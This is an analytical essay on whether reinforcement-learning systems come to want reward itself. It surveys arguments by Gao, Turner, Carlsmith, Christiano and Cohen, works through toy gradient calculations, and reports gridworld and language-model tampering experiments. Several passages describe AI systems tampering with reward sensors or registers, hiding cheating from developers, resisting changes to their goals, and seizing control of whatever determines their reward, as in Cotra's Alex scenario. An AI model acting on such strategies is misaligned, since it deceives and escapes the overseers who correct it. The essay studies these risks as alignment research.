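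Turner later took this possibility more seriously. *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, before it would know what reward was. Turner withdrew this argument in *2025 era reward hacking* because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a system that mainly optimises its reward signal.

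A policy that wants reward in this loose way wants a cluster of related facts, so the third premise is false as worded. But the cluster contains only facts about the world, so the policy still doesn't want reward as such. An engineer also can't use the loose concept to predict what the policy would do in the four unusual runs. If every candidate agreed throughout training, the reward gave the policy no information about which one to prefer when they disagree.

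One can also object that the argument shows only that "wants reward" is ambiguous, not that wanting reward is impossible. The United States has many towns called Springfield, so someone who says they plan to move to "Springfield" hasn't specified which one, but the move is still possible. Similarly, each precise meaning of "wants reward" describes a policy that could exist, and Gao's list includes some of these policies. The only impossible policy is one that wants reward as something separate from everything these precise meanings describe, and people who predict reward-seeking AI probably don't have this in mind.

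This objection seems right. Gao's claim that a policy cannot care about "reward" in an embedded setting is too strong unless "reward" means something separate from every part of the process. But the argument does show that anyone who says a policy wants reward should specify which fact it wants.

### A class of goals

Carlsmith treats reward-seekers as a class whose members value different components of the reward process. They are like engineers who care more about getting good performance reviews than about making good widgets, and who want the reviews for their own sake rather than as a means to something else, such as a raise. Grouping them is useful because they all understand the process that evaluates them and aim at some part of it, but they might behave very differently outside training. One might manipulate sensor readings, another the people or the model judging its work, and a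 third the numbers in a database.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between a policy that cares about the reward it actually receives and one that cares about the reward it would receive if the developers selected its run for training. Suppose the developers use only one run in ten, and a robot can raise its chance of selection from 10% to 90% by behaving strangely, but doing so lowers its score from 40 to 30. If unselected runs earn nothing, behaving strangely raises the robot's expected reward from 4 to 27, so a robot that cares about the reward it actually receives will do it. A robot that cares only about its score if selected will behave normally, because 40 is more than 30.

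The other distinction concerns changes to the reward process. One policy might want to score well under the process used during training, and another under whatever process the developers use later. Only the second has a reason to predict changes to the process and perhaps influence them.

Even the boundary between the task and the reward process can be unclear. Carlsmith treats the reward process as starting at the sensors, but notes that some setups have no obvious sensors. He also doubts that one can always identify a single goal that the designers specified.

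Some definitions don't specify which part of the process counts as reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The researcher Alex Meinke leaves open whether such a model thinks about what the grader wants, what will update its weights or what number is in a memory location. These definitions are convenient for experimenters, but anyone who sets up a choice between reward and the task still has to decide which part counts as reward.

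### One action, one episode or many

A policy that wants a certain number must also have some standard for which occasions count. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode needn't be a whole transcript. For example, if a coding model writes a program and the developers then reward it separately for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the program and the report belong to different episodes, even in the same conversation. Carlsmith defines an episode by time, as the period beyond which a policy can ignore the consequences of its actions without training penalising it.

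The narrowest goal on Redwood Research's list is return on the current action, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has a return equal to the reward for the whole episode, so policies that want either quantity behave the same way.

When rewards arrive at several steps, a policy that wants the highest return on its current action can choose differently from one that wants the largest undiscounted total for the episode. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, and a policy can earn either 3 now or 4 two steps later. The delayed reward adds only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56 to the current action's return, so the first policy takes the 3, while the second waits for the 4.

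Developers can also separate the two goals deliberately. Redwood Research explains that the method in *MONA* adds an overseer's approval of each action to that action's return. Developers can then change the incentive for one step without changing it for the others.

A policy could also want reward beyond the current episode, perhaps for every copy that shares its weights or every model with the same name. If the coding model wants reward only on the current episode, it admits in its report that it cheated, because this episode rewards honesty. If it wants reward across all episodes, it might hide the cheating, since developers who learn about the flaw will fix it and future runs will earn less. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes infer too quickly that if a model wants the reward that training pushes it towards, it wants reward over all time.

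Redwood Research separates both from a policy that wants influence over how the AI behaves once people are using it, and would give up reward to get that influence. That goal is a version of being kept, the last candidate in the table. Even without it, four meanings of reward and three scopes give twelve different goals.

The differences may matter less as systems become more capable. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* describes an AI called Alex and three things that maximising reward might mean to it. If Alex cares about the number recorded in a data centre, it could seize the data centre and edit the number. If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing it is doing well, it could control everything they see. Cotra concludes that under most interpretations, a sufficiently powerful Alex would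 do best by seizing control of whatever determines its reward.

A critic of this view suggested in an online discussion that some reward-like goals might not lead an AI to hold on to power. For example, an AI that wanted to impress the network that scores it could rewrite that network to give high scores, and then stop. A defender replied that the AI would still have seized control of something and done harm with it, and that developers would train against such behaviour until only AIs that held on to power remained. Even if correct, this argument applies only to systems that can overcome human opposition. With weaker systems, engineers need to know what the policy wants to decide whether to look for edited records, pressure on the raters or faked logs.

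### Tampering without wanting reward

Gao explicitly said that a policy could wirehead even if no policy can want reward as such. In Gao's usage, a policy wireheads if it tampers with the reward signal before it reaches the learning algorithm, whatever the policy's objective is. This includes a policy that wants a high number in a particular register, and also one with a fixed routine and no internal goal, like the household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower.

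Even a robot that cares only about sorted parcels could have a reason to tamper with its reward. Suppose a jammed conveyor belt has ruined its run, and it expects that the low reward will change its weights so that it sorts fewer parcels in future. Setting the reward register to a high number might then protect the goal its designers intended.

A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking* recommended drawing the causal chain, then asking where a system intervenes on it and, separately, which part its planning aims at. A model that overwrites a timer to make its code look fast interferes with an input to the reward program, but it might be aiming at a good time on the clock, a high score or a satisfied user.

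Gao compared reinforcement learning to the human brain, with the brain's reward circuitry as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. People know that electrodes in the right place would produce enormous reward, but most don't want them because they desire other things. If someone implanted them anyway, the circuitry would change the person's desires until they wanted to keep the electrodes. Gao described addiction similarly, with a person failing to foresee what a drug will do and the circuitry then making them want it. The comparison is loose because human learning involves more than reinforcement, but it shows how an agent could come to wirehead without initially wanting reward.

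### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asks what the reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to in people. It seems to be both what the brain learns from and the target a person ultimately pursues. The brain could learn from inborn signals, such as those from food and pain. But if these signals were also the target, science and love would be mere means of producing them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. Acquired goals, such as the welfare of one's children, are a more plausible target. But people have to learn such goals, and that learning would already need a target.

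De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind tries to maximise. Similarly, the brain treats light on the retina as evidence of how far away an object is. An earlier essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, also described reward as the evidence from which people learn their values. In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx contrasted this "evidential" view with a "constitutive" one, in which the agent tries to maximise the signal itself. On the evidential view, standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

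In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines basic value. The agent starts with a probability *b*(θ) for each possible θ and updates it after each observation *o*:

*b*′(θ) ∝ *P*(*o*|*s*, *a*, *s*′, θ) *b*(θ)

Here *s* is the old state, *a* the action and *s*′ the new state. Suppose the parcel robot learns in this way and has just set the register to 255. The register will read 255 whatever θ is, so the observation has probability 1 for every θ and doesn't change the robot's beliefs. The robot has learned nothing about basic value, and the number isn't valuable in itself. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its cause.

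A simpler learner can average its signals over time instead of using these probabilities. This works if the signal is right on average, for example if a meal with a basic value of 1 produces signals of 0 and 2 equally often. It fails if the signal is biased. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, averaging over more meals won't correct the estimate.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a reason to doubt that the hidden quantity would prevent tampering, since no observation can refute the hypothesis that receiving the reward is what matters. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by the same authors, illustrates the problem with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 reporting how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent,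 and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. At first the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera records. It tests this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. It receives the number on the paper as its reward, concludes that the camera's number determines its reward, and from then on tries to make the camera record a 1.

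The two accounts make different assumptions about what the agent remembers. The agent with the camera treats each reward it received as a sample of the quantity it is trying to maximise, so the experiment with the sheet of paper settles what that quantity is. De Font-Reaulx's agent treats each reward as a measurement of something else, so it learns nothing about how good the world is from a number it wrote itself. But if this agent initially gave a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the received number is what matters, the experiment would leave that probability at 10%, because both hypotheses predict the same reading. The agent might still tamper if the possible gain were large enough. The protection against tampering therefore depends on the agent's initial beliefs about what the signal measures. De Font-Reaulx also assumes a correctly specified model and evidence that isn't systematically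 misleading.

The evidential view also needs an agent that observes its rewards and forms beliefs about them. A policy trained by policy gradients usually does neither while it acts.

One of de Font-Reaulx's examples shows a gap in Gao's second premise. Kurt tries to maximise holiness, and we can explain his psychology even if nothing is holy. Gao's argument is about behavioural objectives, and an observer has to describe Kurt's by what he brings about, such as hours of prayer. But a mesa-objective is an internal representation, and it could be of something that doesn't exist. A network could likewise choose its actions using a confused idea of reward that corresponds to nothing in its reward process. Engineers couldn't then work out from that idea which parts of the process the network's actions affect, and would have to investigate this separately.

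## Which of these policies training selects

An engineer who knows every policy that could earn a high reward, and what each one aims at, still has to predict which one training will produce. Gao and Turner both wrote about this in 2022 and agree that a trained policy doesn't automatically pursue reward, but they disagree about how much one can predict from knowing which policies score highest.

### Gao's three factors

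In *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022), Gao wrote that three things determine whether an agent wireheads: how powerful the training algorithm is, how easily a policy can carry out the tampering, and the algorithm's inductive biases. An inductive bias is a tendency to find some policies rather than others that would score just as well.

If tampering yields more reward than the task can, every policy with the highest return tampers. A more powerful training algorithm gets closer to the highest return, so a sufficiently powerful one should tend to choose policies that tamper. The policy it chooses need not be capable, and might be a crude routine that only sets the register. A weak algorithm might still train a very capable policy that never tampers.

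In the discussion below Gao's essay, a critic objected that training can reinforce only what a policy actually does, because the algorithm gets no feedback on what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. The reply was that this assumes a weak algorithm. At the other extreme, the training algorithm could be a giant neural network with a detailed model of the world, which chooses policies to try so that it learns as much as possible from each trial. It could predict that a register-setting policy would score well and then test one, without waiting for a robot to stumble on its reward register. The policy-gradient methods behind current language models don't work like this, so how far Gao's conclusion applies to them depends on what their policies happen to try.

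Inductive bias matters most when policies earn the same reward, as they do under a capped score. The same reply suggested that if the simplest policy is one whose goal concerns memory registers, training will probably produce it. The critic doubted that simplicity arguments make reliable predictions about neural networks, and neither side offered evidence. For the parcel robot, it is not even obvious which policy is simpler. Setting a register may take one short command, but a network trained on parcels already represents parcels and may not represent registers at all.

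### Turner's case against starting from the best score

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* starts instead from what a training update changes in the network. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the press strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will judge the idea of pressing it by the motives it already has, which concern trash. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

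Turner later corrected the essay's original claim that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, since an update can also build new ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised this point in the comments. He asked how, on Turner's account, a language model could begin to process the meanings of words if it started with only statistical associations between them. Turner answered with the example of a network in a maze. To become more likely to turn right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, the network has to distinguish exits from walls. Training therefore builds features that represent exits and walls, but the network has no similar need for a feature that represents the number in a register.

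Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is a reply to the common argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want reward. In the mazes where every door was red, for example, selecting for reward would also select for reaching doors and for reaching red objects. Turner's argument is sound as long as these things always accompany reward during training, so it doesn't cover cases in which the robot gets a reward for a badly sorted parcel.

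Another argument appeals to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, that value eventually spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent travels to the cocaine and takes it.

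These theorems have demanding conditions. According to MIT lecture slides, Q-learning can converge to the true values if it visits every state and tries every action infinitely often, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A robot that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit", but this goes too far for small environments, where an agent can try nearly everything. In the simulation by Everitt and colleagues, Q-learning settled on the tile with the corrupt reward.

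### A policy with two actions

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the policy tries. Suppose a policy with one weight, θ, chooses between doing the task, which pays 1, and tampering, which pays 10. Its probability of tampering is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

The expected reward is 10*p* + (1 − *p*), and its gradient is

d*J*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)(10 − 1)

The last factor is the advantage of tampering. The first, *p*, is there because tampering can't earn anything unless it happens. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step along this gradient adds 0.9*p*(1 − *p*) to the weight. The number of steps before the policy tampers half the time depends heavily on where it starts:

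| Starting probability of tampering | Steps until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 120 |
| 0.0001 | About 11,000 |
| 0.000001 | About 1.1 million |
| 0 | Never |

For small starting probabilities *p*, the number of steps is roughly 1/(0.9*p*), so a strategy that starts out a hundred times rarer needs about a hundred times as many steps to take over. Raising the reward for tampering from 10 to 1,000 would reduce the largest number of steps in the table to about 10,000.

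The calculation supports Gao in that the policy ends up tampering from any starting probability above zero, given enough steps. No setting of θ makes honest work stable. More training, larger steps or an algorithm that forces the policy to try unusual actions would shorten the wait. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering stays below 1% until about the last 120 of its 1.1 million steps, so an engineer who samples its behaviour along the way might conclude that training isn't encouraging tampering.

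The calculation also supports Turner, because 1.1 million steps may be far more than anyone runs. The expected gradient averages over everything the policy might do, but a real algorithm learns only from the runs it samples. If the probability of tampering is one in a million per run, there is about a 1% chance that 10,000 runs will include any. Until one does, each honest run makes tampering slightly less likely. If a run does include tampering, it adds about 1 to θ, which multiplies the odds of tampering by about 2.7.

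Tampering that requires a long sequence of exact actions is rarer still. If it takes 300 actions in a row and the policy has an even chance of getting each one right, the starting probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is too small for any reward that fits in a computer's register to offset. The probability is exactly 0 for a robot whose actions cannot affect its reward process.

Training a real network on one task also changes its behaviour on others. In the comments on Turner's essay, Oliver Sourbut noted that an action the policy has never tried can't be reinforced except as a side effect of generalisation. For example, a coding agent rewarded for editing configuration files may become more likely to edit the file that contains its reward program. The starting probability in the table can therefore rise before the policy has ever tampered.

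### When the reward differs slightly from the task

Christiano's main objection to Turner was that, if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to do the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to select the first policy over time. This objection didn't depend on any rare action.

The same formula applies if *p* is the probability that the policy reasons about what will earn reward rather than about the task. If the reward program is perfect, both kinds of reasoning lead to the same actions and earn 1, so the advantage is zero and training favours neither. But if the program makes mistakes, and a policy that anticipates them earns 1.02 on average, *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 54,000 steps. This is slow, but the policy only has to learn, for example, that the people rating its answers like confident ones,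 which is easier than finding a way into the reward machinery.

Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, replied that a policy might still come to value the task. In its first few examples, completing the task and getting a reward usually go together, so the policy could end up valuing either or both. Later, other influences could outweigh a slightly higher reward. One is regularisation, which penalises some settings of the weights regardless of how well they score.

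Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found this plausible if the reward matches the task almost perfectly except when the AI seizes control of the reward. A policy then has to make one improbable leap before it gains anything from caring about reward, so Turner's argument is strong. The claim is less plausible if the reward differs slightly from the task everywhere, as it does when people rate the answers. A policy that cares about reward then gains a little on nearly every task, which favours Christiano's view.

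Wei Dai, also in the comments, described how a policy might move towards reward in small steps. Suppose the designers include the reward in the policy's inputs. A curious policy notices that the reward varies with its own behaviour, considers whether increasing it would be a good idea, and decides that it wouldn't. A slight change to the weights that reversed this decision would raise the policy's expected reward, so there seems to be a gradient towards becoming a reward-maximiser.

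Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, disagreed, arguing that policy-gradient methods don't look ahead in this way and have nothing to reinforce if the policy never answers "yes". Matthew "Vaniver" Gray thought there would be a gradient if some of the network's weights already determined how much it cared about reward. Turner replied that this assumes a great deal about the network. A child who automatically licks any lollipop in sight already gets the reward, and wouldn't get more by also thinking about reward. Who is right about a particular system therefore depends on whether its training includes enough tasks on which habits fail and thinking about reward succeeds.

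### Agents that avoid being changed

Turner also argues that a sufficiently reflective agent will avoid the reward button. If it cares about trash and foresees that pressing the button would make it care about the button, it has a reason not to press, because it can predict that less trash would then end up in the can.

In the comments, Turner illustrated this with an agent that has learned in training to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent stays out of the maze because, if it got the blueberry, the update would make it seek blueberries and it would collect fewer raspberries. In the two-action calculation, such an agent would hold its own *p* at 0.

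Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it must also be able to predict the reward, and so would go and get the blueberry. He expected EfficientZero, a game-playing algorithm that plans with a learned model, to do this. But EfficientZero chooses plans by the reward it predicts, while Turner's agent chooses them by what it has come to value. Knowing that a blueberry would earn a reward of 100 gives Turner's agent no reason to want one, much as an agent that scores plans with its present reward program gains nothing by editing that program.

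Another story in the comments, which Turner edited and accepted as a fair account, applies the idea to human approval. Training rewards an AI whenever people approve of what it does. At first, honest and helpful behaviour earns most of the approval, so the AI develops motives to be honest and helpful. It then becomes capable enough to see that it could trick people and that training would reinforce doing so. It stays well away from such actions so that it doesn't come to want to trick people.

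Daniel Filan doubted this story because a complicated environment should also reward trying new things in case they turn out well. Someone who reads about enough ways to manipulate people will probably become a little manipulative, even if they like people. Turner thought an agent with this habit would learn to avoid experiments that threaten its values. He himself, for example, was curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

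The argument holds only if the agent acquires stable goals, understands how training changes it and gains enough control over its own exploration before it first tampers. Turner advises keeping the button out of the AI's reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.

Such an agent might still interfere with its reward process, like the parcel robot that sets its register to protect its interest in parcels. Pope wrote in a note to the essay that the agent would probably want to control the button, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse.

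### Agents that investigate where reward comes from

The strongest case for expecting tampering is about a kind of agent that Turner's essay mostly sets aside. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an agent that learns what its goal is from its observations and plans how to achieve it in an unfamiliar environment. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes reinforcement learning in these terms, as a program that learns how its actions affect future rewards and then picks actions to maximise them.

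The environment has to be unfamiliar because nobody has a program that simulates the real world. Designers of a chess program can give it the rules, but an agent that acts in the world must learn what its actions do and what determines its reward. When the interviewers asked why one couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better, Cohen answered that there was no clear way to turn a sentence, together with the agent's actions and observations, into a program that does what the sentence means.

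In the magic-box example, the agent's early rewards fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera records. The paper's journal abstract calls this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". More data of the same kind wouldn't show the agent which hypothesis is right.

Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, identifies six assumptions in the paper. The argument's conclusion about tampering depends on four of them.

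The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. People can think of the hypothesis about the camera, so the agent will think of it too.

The agent must also plan sensibly under uncertainty, which includes understanding when information is worth the effort of getting. Such an agent will consider the test with the piece of paper, because its reward would differ under the two hypotheses.

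The agent's inductive bias must not strongly favour the hypothesis its designers prefer. An agent that was certain from the start that only the box mattered would have no reason to run the experiment.

Finally, the experiment must sacrifice little reward whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and can earn 0.6 on each by working honestly. The experiment takes one step. If the box determines the reward, the agent loses at most 0.6. If the camera does, the agent can show it a 1 on each of the remaining 999 steps, raising its total reward from 600 to at least 999. If the camera hypothesis has a 10% probability, the experiment raises the expected total reward by at least 0.1 × 399 − 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39. The expected gain is positive if that probability is above roughly 0.15%.

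How sure the agent must be that a trick will work depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. With only one step left, a successful trick would gain 0.4 and a failed one could lose 0.6, so the agent would need to be more than 60% sure. This is one reason to consider short-sighted, or myopic, agents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss myopia as a possible remedy, along with imitating people and avoiding risk, but have concerns about all of them.

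The other two assumptions are that some available course of action would secure the agent's reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent could defeat people who tried to stop it. The case for tampering doesn't require these two, but Cohen uses all six to conclude that such an agent would cause everyone to die.

The policies in Turner's essay don't satisfy several of the first four assumptions. A policy trained by policy gradients needn't have any hypothesis about where its reward comes from. It also needn't act to find out, since it can score well without learning anything while it acts. If training has given it a goal about trash, it has a strong bias towards the world over the signal. The experiment might also have a significant downside for it. One commenter on Cohen's essay imagined a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines to try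 them because they would redirect the monk's goals. The monk satisfies the assumption about forming hypotheses, but regards the test itself as harmful.

So the two arguments are compatible, and the open question is which kind of agent training produces. The training method alone doesn't determine this. For example, a simple network with no inputs, trained by policy gradients to choose between two levers, learns to pull the left one if it gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. If someone swaps the rewards after training, the network keeps pulling the left lever, because nothing in it responds to reward.

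Suppose a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one choice to the next, can see its past rewards and is trained in the same way on a machine whose payoffs swap from time to time. After training ends and its weights are fixed, it still responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times, getting nothing, and switching to the other. The policy-gradient algorithm did no planning, but it produced a policy that uses reward as evidence and acts to get more of it. We can't tell from its lever pulls whether such a network would also interfere with the number it receives as reward.

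### Systems that know about reward before training begins

Language models complicate Turner's account because they have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025 era reward hacking*, Turner gave this as one reason for thinking reward optimisation more likely than it had seemed to Turner in 2022. Another reason is that a model may have learned from its training text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may act that way once it regards itself as a clever AI. Turner also now thinks that someone who wanted a model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

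In the two-action calculation, all of these raise the starting probability. They turn a thought the policy might never have had into one it has occasionally, and the table shows how much difference that can make. Training still favours the thought only if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

Turner's remaining prediction would be false if standard training produced a system that, when it had to choose between doing its task and getting more reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time in a variety of contexts. This would have to happen without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, so exploiting a badly written test wouldn't count.

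Many people who say that AIs want reward mean something weaker than that AIs will tamper with the register that stores it. One reader of Turner's 2025 essay means that an AI does whatever would make the reward program return a higher number if nobody had tampered with it. Christiano's argument about imperfect reward programs supports this weaker prediction much better than the prediction about registers. A policy can learn to anticipate its raters' mistakes from thousands of ordinary tasks, none of which rewards it for tampering.

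Turner's original essay had already mentioned a way in which broad training might favour thoughts about reward. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but thinking about reward could help with both. In March 2026 Meinke turned this idea into a toy mathematical model. It sorts a policy's runs in each environment into those in which it reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward in an environment is then

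*J* = *p* *s*_reward + (1 − *p*) *s*_local

where *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking run, *s*_reward is the average reward of such runs, and *s*_local is the average reward of the others. Meinke calls the second average a local skill because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. As training proceeds, all three quantities can rise, at different speeds, and progress in one environment can carry over to others.

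In a single environment, if reasoning about reward starts out more successful than the local skill, training makes it more common, but the local skill also improves. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking has become common, training no longer favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is therefore less likely to become common if its starting probability is low or the local skill is learned quickly.

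Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it carries over between them and local skills don't. Suppose the two-action task came in 1,000 versions, and the same weight controlled the choice in all of them. Each step would sum 1,000 gradients, and a policy that started at a probability of one in a million would reach one half in about 1,100 steps instead of 1.1 million. A habit that worked in only one version would get only that version's updates.

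Meinke found that under these conditions, training selects reward-seeking once the number of environments passes a critical value. This value is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in how easy they were to learn and how similar they were to each other.

This follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real system. The model assumes that each run is either reward-seeking or not, and that improving a local skill doesn't also improve reward-seeking runs. In practice, reward-seeking runs need local skills too, because working out what a grader rewards does little for an AI that can't write the program. Meinke warns against taking the details seriously and proposes testing the model on small language models in which experimenters can measure or set these quantities.

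Reward-seeking is also not the only thing that carries over between tasks; a commenter pointed out that arithmetic does too. Training might instead favour a general habit of reading the instructions carefully, especially if the reward program is accurate. The model helps explain why a wide range of training tasks could favour reward-seeking, but only if thinking about reward gives a persistent advantage, which depends on how those tasks are scored.

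### Evolution

Evolution is Turner's main example of selection failing to produce a system that wants what it was selected for. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), but it produced people who want food, friends and sex, and who use contraception. Turner concludes that "we select for X" does not imply "we get something that optimises X".

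This refutes the claim that the implication holds automatically, but it is weaker evidence about what training will usually produce. Christiano thought that people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Contraception is also very new by evolutionary standards, so selection has had little time to respond to it.

The analogy has a more important limit for language models. For nearly all of human history, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so no one could have inherited a tendency to pursue it. This corresponds to a starting probability of 0 in the two-action calculation. A language model, however, does have the concept of reward. Evolution also acts on genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, and it can't correct an individual during their lifetime, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the network's own weights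 thousands of times.

### Electrodes and addiction

Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment with rats supports the prediction that an animal will keep tampering with its reward once it has started, but provides no evidence that it would look for a way to start. The rats seem to be the clearest case of animals that seek reward for its own sake, but they didn't have to discover that stimulating the brain was possible or arrange the surgery. In Gao's terms, the experimenters made tampering extremely easy, and the rats then learned to do it through an ordinary learning process.

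People mostly avoid such electrodes and drugs. Gao attributes this both to their other desires and to the brain's reward circuitry being a weak training algorithm. The rest of the brain can get around it by keeping certain rewards out of reach, for example by not having cigarettes in the house. Turner similarly argues that people learn to care about things such as dogs, and that a person who cares about dogs doesn't want to become someone who cares only about stimulation.

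Turner grants that some people value reward strongly and many value it a little. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without any pleasure, unless they really needed the calories. This is awkward for the view that learned goals mostly concern the outside world, although Turner claims only that reward won't be the main goal.

It is uncertain how much any of this applies to AI, because people may not be reinforcement learners in the relevant sense. Christiano doubts that learning from an inborn reward could explain the fear of death, or parents' wish for their children to succeed, and thinks other processes in the brain strongly affect what people want. Byrnes considers the brain a reinforcement learning system with additional parts, but calls this a conjecture. Pleasure also may not correspond to the brain's training signal. Turner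 admits not knowing how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the brain receives and the reward it expected.

Even people who accept the analogy draw different lessons from it. Gray emphasised that some people do become addicted to heroin, and argued that avoiding a drug because others have warned against it isn't a reliable strategy for a superintelligent system. Turner emphasised how much people vary, and argued that if some are hardly tempted by heroin, fairly small differences between people must be enough to prevent addiction. Designers who understood those differences could aim for the same result in an AI.

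## Experiments with agents that can change their own reward

Researchers have given trained systems access to part of the reward process and measured how often the systems tamper with it. The results depend heavily on which part is accessible and how easily the system comes across it.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a small garden of tomato plants. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent walks onto the tile with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered. The reward program works correctly throughout, but the bucket corrupts the sensor data it relies on. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that really are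 watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each: A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, so ordinary training can select input tampering when the tampering takes only a few steps across a grid. This doesn't show that either network had the objective of seeing watered tomatoes, since "go to that tile and stay there" fits the behaviour equally well. Leike and colleagues also point out that nothing in the agent's data shows that the bucket only makes the plants look watered. The data would be the same if the agent had found a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.

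AI Safety Gridworlds also includes a grid in which the agent can alter itself. A flask of whisky is worth 5 and a gold coin 50, but an agent that drinks the whisky then acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent, drank the whisky when trained with its usual Q-learning update, but learned to avoid it when trained with the Sarsa update instead. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will then take the best actions it knows, while Sarsa takes the later random actions into account. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they alone didn't determine which policy training would produce.

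Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran these grids with language models. Their prompts showed the grid as text and listed the possible moves, but didn't describe the task or the reward. These were the average scores in the tomato garden:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
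| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so even GPT-5-mini was far from making full use of the bucket. Nobody had told the models what earned reward, so the gap between the columns is weak evidence that they were pursuing it. A model that moved onto the bucket tile by chance and treated its observations there as accurate would produce the same gap.

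Good scores can mislead too. In another grid, the agent should accept that one tile on its route may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden score, but only because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. It later concluded that it must have picked the item up.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models directly on the observed reward, using other grids from the collection. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden scores. The models were competent enough from the start to find a policy that earned a fairly high reward, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Encouraging them to explore more didn't solve the problem.

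### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In the simulated room REALab, the distance between two blocks serves as the register that stores the reward, so an agent can change its recorded reward by moving the blocks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents to collect apples there. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking the large apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the reward program had written.

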